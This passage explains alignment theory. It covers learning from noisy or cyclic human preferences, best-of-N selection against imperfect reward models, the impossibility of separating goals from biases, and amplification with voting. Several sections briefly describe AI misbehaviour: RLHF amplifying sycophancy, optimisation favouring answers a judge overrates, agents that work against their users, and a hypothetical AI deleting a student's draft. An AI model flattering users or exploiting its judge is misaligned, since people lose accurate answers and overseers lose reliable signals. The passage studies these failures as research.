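Chess players also get frequent, clear feedback from losing, so their most popular move is often decent. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

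### Other ways to outperform a source

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect *skill denoising* and distinguish it from two others. In *skill selection*, the model learns each subject mainly from people who know it. In *skill generalization*, it combines facts even though no single person knew all of them. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts, so that the models couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere.

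In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew as few as 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about all the rest. At a temperature of zero, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Even when most experts are wrong about a fact, the truth can be the most common answer if their false beliefs all differ.

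Abreu and colleagues say that denoising requires uncorrelated errors, and that this condition rarely holds because real non-experts often share misconceptions. But a vote succeeds as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Correlated errors make it fail when they make a wrong answer the most common.

Skill selection can work even without a low temperature, because it does not assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% on the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the material on their own subject and the other writes the rest, a model that simply imitates this material is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. In the simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when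 each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but their simulation seems to draw each expert's false beliefs separately, so it doesn't test that claim. The remedy may also be weaker for alignment data than for internet text, because an annotator who rates whatever comes next in a queue can't choose familiar subjects the way people writing online can.

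Questions in the generalization test required one fact from each of two experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. These experts made no errors, so the result concerns gaps in people's knowledge rather than their inconsistency.

### Learning from one noisy label per case

Preference datasets seldom contain many judgments of the same pair of answers, so a model must average over similar cases. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this for labels that are randomly flipped with probability ε. If the two kinds of case are far enough apart in the model's internal representation and there are enough examples, the model's error stays near zero even when ε is close to one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information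 and the model can only guess.

Learning from noisy labels takes more data. For cases that are hard to tell apart, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. Raising that share from 30% to 45% therefore requires about 16 times as many examples.

Im and Li checked the pattern by deliberately reversing labels in two sets of statements and training Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on them. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make a certain kind of trade. The model initially separated the statements in the second set more clearly, and its accuracy on that set held up at higher rates of wrong labels.

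Random error alone is therefore unlikely to limit how well a model can perform. But the theorem assumes that the reversals are unrelated to the content, which isn't true when raters are misled by confident prose.

### When the majority is wrong

A small example shows how the same method can help or hurt. Suppose that raters answer yes-or-no questions. On ordinary questions, 70% of them are right. On a fraction q of trick questions, a misleading cue draws most people to the wrong answer and only 40% are right. An average rater scores

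0.7(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.7 − 0.3q.

An imitator that has learned the majority answer to every question gets all the ordinary questions right and all the trick questions wrong, so it scores 1 − q, where q is the fraction of trick questions.

| Share of trick questions | Average rater | Majority-answer imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 70% |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |

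The two scores are equal when 1 − q = 0.7 − 0.3q, which gives q = 3/7. The imitator does better than the people it copies when q is below 3/7 and worse when q is above it.

The imitator also makes different mistakes from the raters. At q = 0.3 it is more accurate overall, but it gets every trick question wrong, whereas raters get 40% of them right. If a mistake on a trick question does more than 1.75 times as much harm as one on an ordinary question, the imitator does more harm than the raters despite its higher accuracy. Asking another rater would sometimes catch a mistake on a trick question, but asking the imitator again would not.

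Developers can't determine q from the labels. A question on which 60% of raters choose the wrong answer looks the same as one on which 60% choose the right answer. With more than two options, the right answer can be the most common choice even if only 40% of raters choose it, for instance if the others divide evenly among three wrong answers.

Votes among AI models show the same problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) took majority votes over repeated answers from small language models to 198 difficult science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one family of models and 66% for another. Overall accuracy can still rise if the gains on other questions are larger, for example if voting raises a 60% chance to nearly 100% on one question and lowers a 10% chance to zero on another. Using the level of agreement to decide when to vote changed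 accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, because agreement was a poor guide to correctness.

Using different models doesn't necessarily make the errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires the correct answers. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't reliably identify the right answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A panel of strong AI judges may therefore contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

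### Choosing the highest score

A low-temperature model gives the answer that people give most often. Optimisation against a reward model selects for the highest-scoring answer, however rare it is. The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Picking the answer with the highest score favors answers that the judge overrates. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average to zero over all answers, but a high score can come from high quality or a positive error, and the top-scoring answer usually has both. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected true quality of only 1.8.

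*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula. The expected overrating is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, h² is 0.5, σ is √2 and κ is 2.51, so the overrating is 1.77. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that κ grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which means that it rises ever more slowly but never stops.

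The winner in this example is overrated but still better than a typical answer, and more candidates would improve it further. Selection becomes harmful if the judge makes larger errors about bad answers than about good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) proves this for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ respectively. If right answers score higher on average (μ₁ > μ₂) but wrong answers' scores vary more (σ₂ > σ₁), then accuracy first rises with the number of candidates, N, and later falls towards zero.

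To see why, note that the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few candidates, the means decide which group has the higher maximum. With many, the second term dominates, and the group with the larger spread wins. The two maxima are equal at about

n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)].

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, with a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This is quite a good judge, which prefers the right answer in 80% of comparisons between a right one and a wrong one. Numerical integration gives these results for best-of-N sampling:

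| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 28% |

The formula gives n* = 90. Yano and colleagues note that this is only a rough guide to where wrong answers catch up, and in the example accuracy starts to fall well before that point. The judge is the same in every row, so its pairwise accuracy never changes. A developer who measured only how often the reward model agrees with people on pairs of answers would miss this decline.

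Yano and colleagues also scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. Accuracy rose steadily with N in some pairs and fell after a peak in others. A rule that estimated n* from the scores alone and stopped early improved accuracy only in the second group. The theorem covers only questions with a definite answer, but it seems plausible that a few bad essays or pieces of advice would also get extremely high scores from the judge.

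*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a related result without assuming normal distributions. If true quality rises with the judge's score up to some point and falls beyond it, then once an extra candidate stops helping, no further candidates will help. The result may not hold for an average over many prompts, since easy and hard prompts may peak at different places.

A bias that raters share adds to the problem of inconsistent judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief. The reward learned from their preferences favours agreement, so optimising for it makes the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before training. On this analysis, optimisation amplifies the raters' bias but doesn't create it, so even a small bias matters.

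### How much information feedback can carry

The arguments so far concern how a model uses human judgments, whereas Cao proves a bound on how much information it can get from them. A person loses some detail when forming a judgment about what they want, and more when expressing it. Each step has its own capacity, and the C in the bound is the smaller of the two.

For M possible wishes, the general form of the lower bound on the average loss, with C in bits, is

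(ε + Δ) × [1 − (C + 1)/log₂M].

Here ε is the largest possible loss from the right response to any wish, and Δ is the extra loss from responding as if the person wanted something else. (The earlier example, with 1,024 possibilities, four bits and a minimum error of 50%, had ε = 0 and Δ = 1.) More training data don't lower the bound, because even a model that perfectly captured how people express themselves would have to infer what a particular person wants from a single message.

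The bound assumes that the M possibilities are equally likely before the feedback arrives, even given the context. A language model that already has a lot of information about people may have only a handful of serious possibilities to choose between. The bound is also weak unless a wrong guess causes a large loss. Suppose a person has one of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven items in mind, and the loss is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Two rankings may differ on just one of the 21 pairs, so Δ is 1/21, and with four bits of feedback the lower bound on the loss is less than 3%.

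The bound also assumes one message for each new wish. Two independent four-bit messages about the same wish could carry up to eight bits, which would lower the minimum error in the first example from 50% to 10%, and a third message would reduce it to zero.

The bound applies even to a perfectly consistent person, who sends at most one bit by answering a single A-or-B question. Someone who reliably says the opposite of what they mean sends just as much information, and a model that accounts for the habit can recover the intended answer. Noise reduces C, but a systematic error may leave C unchanged and still cause errors in any model that doesn't account for it.

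Cao never measures the capacity C for real annotators, so nobody knows whether the limit is close to current performance or far below it. The paper also gives an upper bound on the error, but when he writes it in terms of C, it is at least √(C/2), with C in nats (about 1.44 bits each). For four bits, this comes to 1.18, but the loss can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Oddly, the bound also gets weaker as feedback becomes more informative.

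Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that many labels concern the same underlying preferences, and so reaches a different conclusion about the value of more data. In this model, the log-odds that a rater picks the better answer are βδ, where δ is how much better it is and β is how much attention the rater gives to the difference. The minimum error falls as informative labels accumulate. Finding out which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 3.24/(β²δ²) labels, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many. If δ is 1, for example, the minimum is 13 labels when β is 0.5 and 1,296 when β is 0.05. If raters give no attention to the difference, no number of labels can achieve this accuracy.

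More data can't remove the limit on accuracy that arises when people would give the same feedback whichever of two goals was right. *NL-PAC* (2026) proves that if the two goals call for different answers in a share D of cases, any learner will be wrong at least D/2 of the time under one of them. For example, if raters can't tell true answers from merely persuasive ones, and the two differ in 20% of cases, no model that learns only from these raters can be guaranteed an error rate below 10%.

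## Mathematical limits on inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Most of the results so far assume that people have consistent preferences and report them with errors. If people's preferences are cyclic, there is no ranking for a reward model to recover. The scores it learns can then depend on which pairs the annotators happened to see.

### What a reward model does with a cycle

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It sets the log-odds that people choose A over B equal to the difference between two scores, r(A) − r(B). (This is the RLHF formula given earlier, written another way.) Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Each difference would then have to be ln 2, or about 0.69. But

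[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

so the three differences can't all be positive, and no set of scores fits.

When no set of scores fits the choices exactly, training finds the closest fit. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. In the example, each answer wins two-thirds of the time against one rival and one-third against the other, which averages to one half. If all three pairs are equally common, the scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every comparison. A developer who looked only at the scores would think that annotators had no preference between the answers, even though they prefer one answer two to one in every pair.

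The scores stay equal only if the pairs are equally common. If annotators see each of the two pairs that include A twice as often as the pair B and C, the best-fitting scores are about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B. C scores highest because it beats A, the answer that appears most often. The model then predicts that people will choose C over B 58% of the time, but they do so 33% of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on the sampling whenever the Bradley–Terry formula can't match people's preferences exactly.

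### Cycles without inconsistent people

Pooling can produce the same two-in-three cycle from people who never contradict themselves. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, who rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. This is the Condorcet paradox again: the adviser had the same three rankings on different days, and here different people hold them. A cycle in a preference dataset is therefore not evidence that any annotator is inconsistent. To find out whether one is, a developer would need a record of who made each choice, and the same people would have to judge all three pairs, preferably more than once. (Individual cycles do seem to exist, but only in a minority of people, even with gambles designed to produce them.)

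Cycles can appear even when everybody agrees about the quality of every answer. Munos and colleagues show this with the dice behind Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. If the quality of three AI models' answers varied like the numbers on those dice, ranking the models by head-to-head wins would produce the same cycle.

### Nash learning from human feedback

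An alternative to scoring each answer is a pairwise preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. It can represent a cycle as easily as a ranking, but choosing which answer to give remains a problem because every answer in the cycle loses to another.

Munos and colleagues treat this as a game between two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer some probability. They look for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

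max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and no rival beats it more than half the time.

For the example, let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always answers A ties with A, beats B two times in three and beats C one time in three, so its win rate is

a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6.

This is at most one half only if b ≤ c. The same calculation requires c ≤ a for a rival that always answers B, and a ≤ b for one that always answers C. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose two times in three to one that always answered C.

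Nash policies also change more gradually than reward-maximising ones as the population changes. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of people who each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. Groups of equal size produce the same kind of cycle. If one group makes up 32% of the population and the others 34% each, one answer scores slightly higher than the rest, and a system that only maximises reward always gives that answer. If the first group grows to 35%, the system switches entirely to a different answer, while the Nash probabilities move only from 34%, 34% and 32% to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%. In practice the switch would be smaller, because developers penalise drift from the starting model and a slight difference in scores does little to offset that penalty.

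The researchers tested the method on summarising text, with a larger language model as the judge. The best Nash version beat an RLHF model about 60% of the time, but they caution that the comparison isn't fair because the two systems learned from different models of human preference. Their results also contain a cycle: the RLHF model beat one Nash variant 51.1% of the time, that variant beat a second 51.2% of the time, and the second beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. These margins are so small that the cycle could easily be due to chance.

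### Recent work on cyclic preferences

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that most theoretical work in the field used formulas that rule out cycles. Researchers have since built on the Nash approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the Bradley–Terry scores and add a second term for cycles:

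log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A,B), where c(B,A) = −c(A,B).

In the example, the three scores are equal and c(A,B) is ln 2. Combining scores with the extra term is useful when people's preferences form a cycle among three good answers but everyone prefers a fourth. The fourth answer gets a high score, and the extra term preserves the cycle among the other three. Huang and colleagues prove that an earlier formula without separate scores can't represent every case of this kind.

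The measured gains are small. On a benchmark in which models mostly pick the best of four answers, the combined formula scored 57.6% and Bradley–Terry scored 55.9% with a small language model. With a larger one, they scored 71.0% and 70.1%. Cycles in human preferences are a doubtful explanation for the difference. When the researchers removed a constraint the theory relies on, the larger model's score fell by 1.0 points in one version and rose by 0.6 in another, so differences of this size may mean little. They also found that the term for cycles may have captured part of the ordinary ranking. Their direct test of cycles used preferences they had constructed to be cyclic.

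Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how cyclic a set of preferences is by its distance from the closest set that scores could produce. With log-odds, the distance is zero for data that fit Bradley–Terry and 0.69 for the three-way cycle. Their own training method repeatedly replaces an answer with another chosen at random, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. They prove that when the distance is small, this method, reward-based training and Nash learning all lead to nearly the same policy. The case for the newer methods therefore depends on how cyclic real preferences are, which the experiments above don't show.

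Koriyama and Liang also object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it trains a policy to do well against the worst possible rival policy. When a user asks for a recipe, no rival policy is competing with the answer.

### Should an AI reproduce a cycle?

How well the Nash policy handles a cycle depends on where the cycle came from. In the three-person example, each person has a clear favourite and the Nash policy gives it to them a third of the time, which is fairer than always giving the same person their favourite. An AI that asked people what they wanted could give everyone their favourite every time.

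If a cycle arises because people ignore small differences, as in Tversky's gambles, a policy that preserves the cycle also preserves the effects of that shortcut. If A, B and C are answers to a medical question and only A is true, giving A a third of the time is a bad result even if it matches the votes.

Nash learning also does not correct an error that most people share. If 60% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to each of the alternatives, the Nash policy always gives that answer, because no alternative is preferred to it more than 40% of the time. A system that maximised a Bradley–Terry score would do the same.

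### Goals and errors that behaviour can't separate

To tell whether a cycle in someone's choices reflects a preference or a mistake, a developer has to separate what the person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two.

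"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π.

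An annotator who always picks the longer answer might like detail and be good at spotting it. The annotator might instead want short answers but reliably choose the wrong one, or have no preference and choose out of habit. All three explanations predict the same ratings. More ratings would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. In the notation used earlier, a constant lean b in someone's judgments could be an error or part of what they value.

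Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging by his confidence that he has the better hand.

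An AI can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under some possible reward function its loss, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. They then compare a sensible account of a person with some absurd ones.

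| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Money, health, friendship and so on | Pursues these with human biases |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of habits |
| Perfect | To do exactly what they do | Succeeds every time |
| Perverse | To avoid doing exactly what they do | Fails every time |
| Reversed | The opposite of the sensible goals | Plans in the opposite way |

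In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the goal produces the person's behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The indifferent, perfect and perverse explanations consist of that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as short as possible. The reversed explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

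The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and people disagree about these things even when they agree about the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a theorem. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account was shortest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

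### Assumptions that make inference possible

People guess one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and an AI would also need some to infer people's goals.

The Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF assumes that people tend to choose the option they prefer, and do so more reliably when the preference is stronger. This rules out the explanation that people choose the opposite of what they want, but it also treats every consistent tendency in their choices as a preference.

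A developer could also build in known biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An AI designed to account for the planning fallacy would infer that the student underestimated the work. An AI designed instead to assume that the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and could then delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

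Evidence other than choices could also help. If observers could see Alice's reasoning, they might find that she had calculated her odds from the cards, which would suggest that she wanted the money. But they would have to know that a particular quantity in her head was an estimate of her odds, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that this is an old and difficult problem. Response times are easier to measure and can show that a cycle has a systematic cause, but they don't distinguish a consistent misreading from a preference. Observers could also ask people directly, but people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions.

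### Learning a person's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn someone's biases and goals together. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around a grid with some squares worth reaching and others worth avoiding. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were versions of the first six that chose partly at random.

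To get around the impossibility result, the researchers had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. That still doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the AI knows the demonstrator's goals on some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to rational. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an AI would obtain by pursuing the goals it inferred.

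| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Six without random errors | Six with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Assume planning with random errors | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Learn the biases, with some goals known | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Learn the biases with no such starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
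| Assume perfect planning, with exact calculation | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

Learning the biases did best on average, but the gains came from demonstrators who also made random errors. For demonstrators who made no random errors, it did about as well as assuming that they planned perfectly, even though five of the six were biased. The clearest advantage over the better of the two fixed assumptions was about eight points, and it required knowing some of the goals in advance.

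The last row shows that using a neural network reduced performance. An exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect planning outperformed every learned model on the demonstrators without random errors. It may have done so well because the AI only had to identify the best square, which biased demonstrators often reached eventually. Shah and colleagues conclude that learned models of planning were not yet accurate enough to be practical. A better network than those of 2019 might close the gap, but it would still need the assumptions, without which the method obtained almost nothing.

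### When irrationality makes goals easier to infer

A perfectly rational person's choices between two options don't reveal how strongly they prefer one, because they always choose the better one, even if they prefer it only slightly. If someone makes more mistakes when the options are close, how often they make mistakes shows how strong their preference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that random errors of this kind can make choices far more informative than perfect ones. Reward models already depend on this, because they infer the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. But the inference works only if the system knows how error-prone the person is, since a careful person with a weak preference and a careless person with a strong one can make the same choices.

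Systematic biases can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible goals that put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the goal. One who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. After observing the far-sighted driver, the AI gave the true goal a probability of about 25%, no better than chance, compared with about 50% after observing the short-sighted driver. In simpler simulated tasks, all but one of the biases they tested improved inference at some strength.

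The improvement requires a correct model of the bias. When the AI wrongly assumed that a biased person made only random errors, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they never noticed a larger one further away, but an AI that assumes random errors concludes that they value the two about equally. When the AI assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often still avoided the worst results.

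This is a more serious failure than Shah and colleagues found for the same assumption, perhaps because Chan and colleagues penalised confident mistakes heavily. Neither experiment involved people, whose biases mix in ways nobody has fully described, but the simulations suggest that a shared bias need not limit an AI that has a good model of it. To build such a model, developers would need cases in which they knew what people wanted, or at least which answer was right.

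### Is there a true preference underneath?

All these methods assume that people are pursuing a consistent goal even when they make errors. Economists have argued about this assumption for years, because they often measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and inconsistent choices leave it unclear which preferences to use.

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't require guessing what people really want. By this criterion, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the wording or circumstances. If someone's choice in the disease problem depends on the wording, the criterion ranks neither program above the other.

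The criterion also breaks cycles. Someone might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered two options at a time, but must choose one, say A, when offered all three. The criterion then ranks A above B, because the person never chooses B when A is available, and likewise ranks B above C. It leaves A and C unranked, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. Whichever option the person picks from all three, the criterion removes at least one ranking from the cycle.

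However, the criterion often gives no answer. If a person reverses a choice between two options even once, the pair is left unranked, and annotators often reverse their choices. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude choices made by people who misunderstood the options, which would help. But deciding what counts as a misunderstanding requires an assumption about people's errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that analysts can't infer that assumption from the choices alone.

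Other behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent. In a framing effect, for example, someone may want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, without any false belief or faulty reasoning. Correcting their reasoning would then not stop the choice from depending on where the cake is.

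*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It treats rationality as a standard of coherence that people's preferences ought to meet, not as a process already at work in their minds. This avoids the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine which preferences to keep. Reversing any one of the three preferences in the cycle makes them coherent, and each reversal puts a different option at the top of the ranking.

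Purification would be easier to defend if people came to agree after reflecting on their inconsistencies, but the evidence from choices is mixed at best. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. This shows that reflection can change people's minds, but not that it brings them closer to a preference they had all along.

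In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that human values are made up of preferences. They propose aligning AI with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would agree on. A medical assistant, for example, would follow standards of good medical advice rather than the preferences of patients or annotators. Some inconsistent judgments could then be measured against a correct answer, because an annotator can be wrong about whether advice meets a standard. The standards would not make annotators more reliable, and people would first have to agree on them.

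## Theory of breaking judgment into many small steps

Even if people agreed on standards for good advice, they would apply them inconsistently. Amplification and debate are meant to avoid this problem by asking people only small questions, which they are more likely to answer correctly, and building large judgments from the answers. But a large judgment may need thousands of small ones, and a few mistakes could make it wrong.

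### How errors build up and how voting removes them

Suppose that a conclusion depends on 20 yes-or-no steps, all of which must be right, and that an agent (a person or a model) gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 steps are right only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. Now let three copies of the agent do each step and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens with probability

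3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%.

All 20 steps then succeed 0.99275²⁰ = 86% of the time.

The last column of the table assumes that on 2% of steps every copy makes the same mistake. The copies' other mistakes are independent, and each copy is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

| Votes per step | All 20 steps right, independent errors | All 20 steps right, errors partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
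| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 98% | 66% |
| unlimited | 100% | 67% |

Independent errors take few votes to remove. With nine votes per step, even a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 97% of the time. But the success rate in the last column can't exceed 0.98²⁰ = 67%, no matter how many votes are taken.

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, described a repair of this kind, called reliability amplification, in 2016. He was concerned with agents that occasionally work against the people they are meant to help, a worse failure than a wrong answer. His procedure draws three agents at random, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

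If 1% of agents are bad, about 0.03% of groups of three contain two or more bad agents, and those groups probably fail. About 3% of groups contain exactly one. Picking a proposal at random in these groups would choose the bad agent's a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. If the two good agents can reduce that to a tenth of the time, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

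The scheme works only if good agents can recognise good proposals. Recognising them is harder than running a computer program three times and comparing the outputs, because complex questions have many acceptable answers. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, three copies will usually give three different answers. A vote can't get the failure rate below 1% unless the copies can tell which answer is bad. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could also sway the discussion.

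Voting also takes time that the agents could have spent on the question. Christiano expected amplification to raise capability and lower reliability, and voting to do the reverse. Suppose that amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of voting subtracts Δ and divides the error rate by R. Undoing the damage takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, so the combination gains capability only if

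Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, amplification might add 10 units of capability and make errors eight times as common. If each round of voting halves the errors but removes 2 units of capability, three rounds restore reliability and leave a gain of 4 units. If each round removes 4 units, the result is a net loss. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

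Majority voting doesn't help with questions that most agents get wrong. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

### Training each model on the previous team's answers

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each newly distilled model assists the team in the next round. Any mistakes the model has learned therefore enter that round.

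Suppose that each answer in a round uses ten answers from the previous model, that a single wrong one makes the new answer wrong, and that the new model copies the team perfectly. The share of wrong answers then changes as follows.

| | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Three independent votes | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | below 0.001% |
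| Three independent votes | 5% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| Any number of votes, all errors shared | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |

With three independent votes, the error rate shrinks each round if it starts below about 3.5% and grows if it starts higher. Training also adds error each round because the copying is imperfect. If it adds 0.5 percentage points, a process that starts at 1% error settles at about 0.6%. If it adds more than about 0.85 points, the error rate grows each round regardless of where it starts.

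The two middle rows assume that copies of a model make independent errors, which is doubtful because the copies have the same weights. At low temperature they will usually give the same answer, so extra votes add little. Distillation might remove some random errors, just as chess models trained on weak players learned to avoid the players' blunders. But the next model also learns to reproduce any error that the whole team shares.

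The last row is a worst case, because people often reach the right conclusion even when one of their premises is wrong. An argument with several independent supports can still hold if one of them fails.

### Christiano's case for amplification

In a written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Christiano argued that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. Rewarding a model for whatever wins approval would be one such pressure. He planned to build weak agents without these pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. His case doesn't depend on good parts always making a good whole. The imitators might "mess up all over the place", but he wanted a design in which being less competent would not make the system less aligned.

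If he is right, much human inconsistency is less dangerous than it looks. A person's lapses would make the system less competent, which voting could partly correct, but they would not make it work against people.

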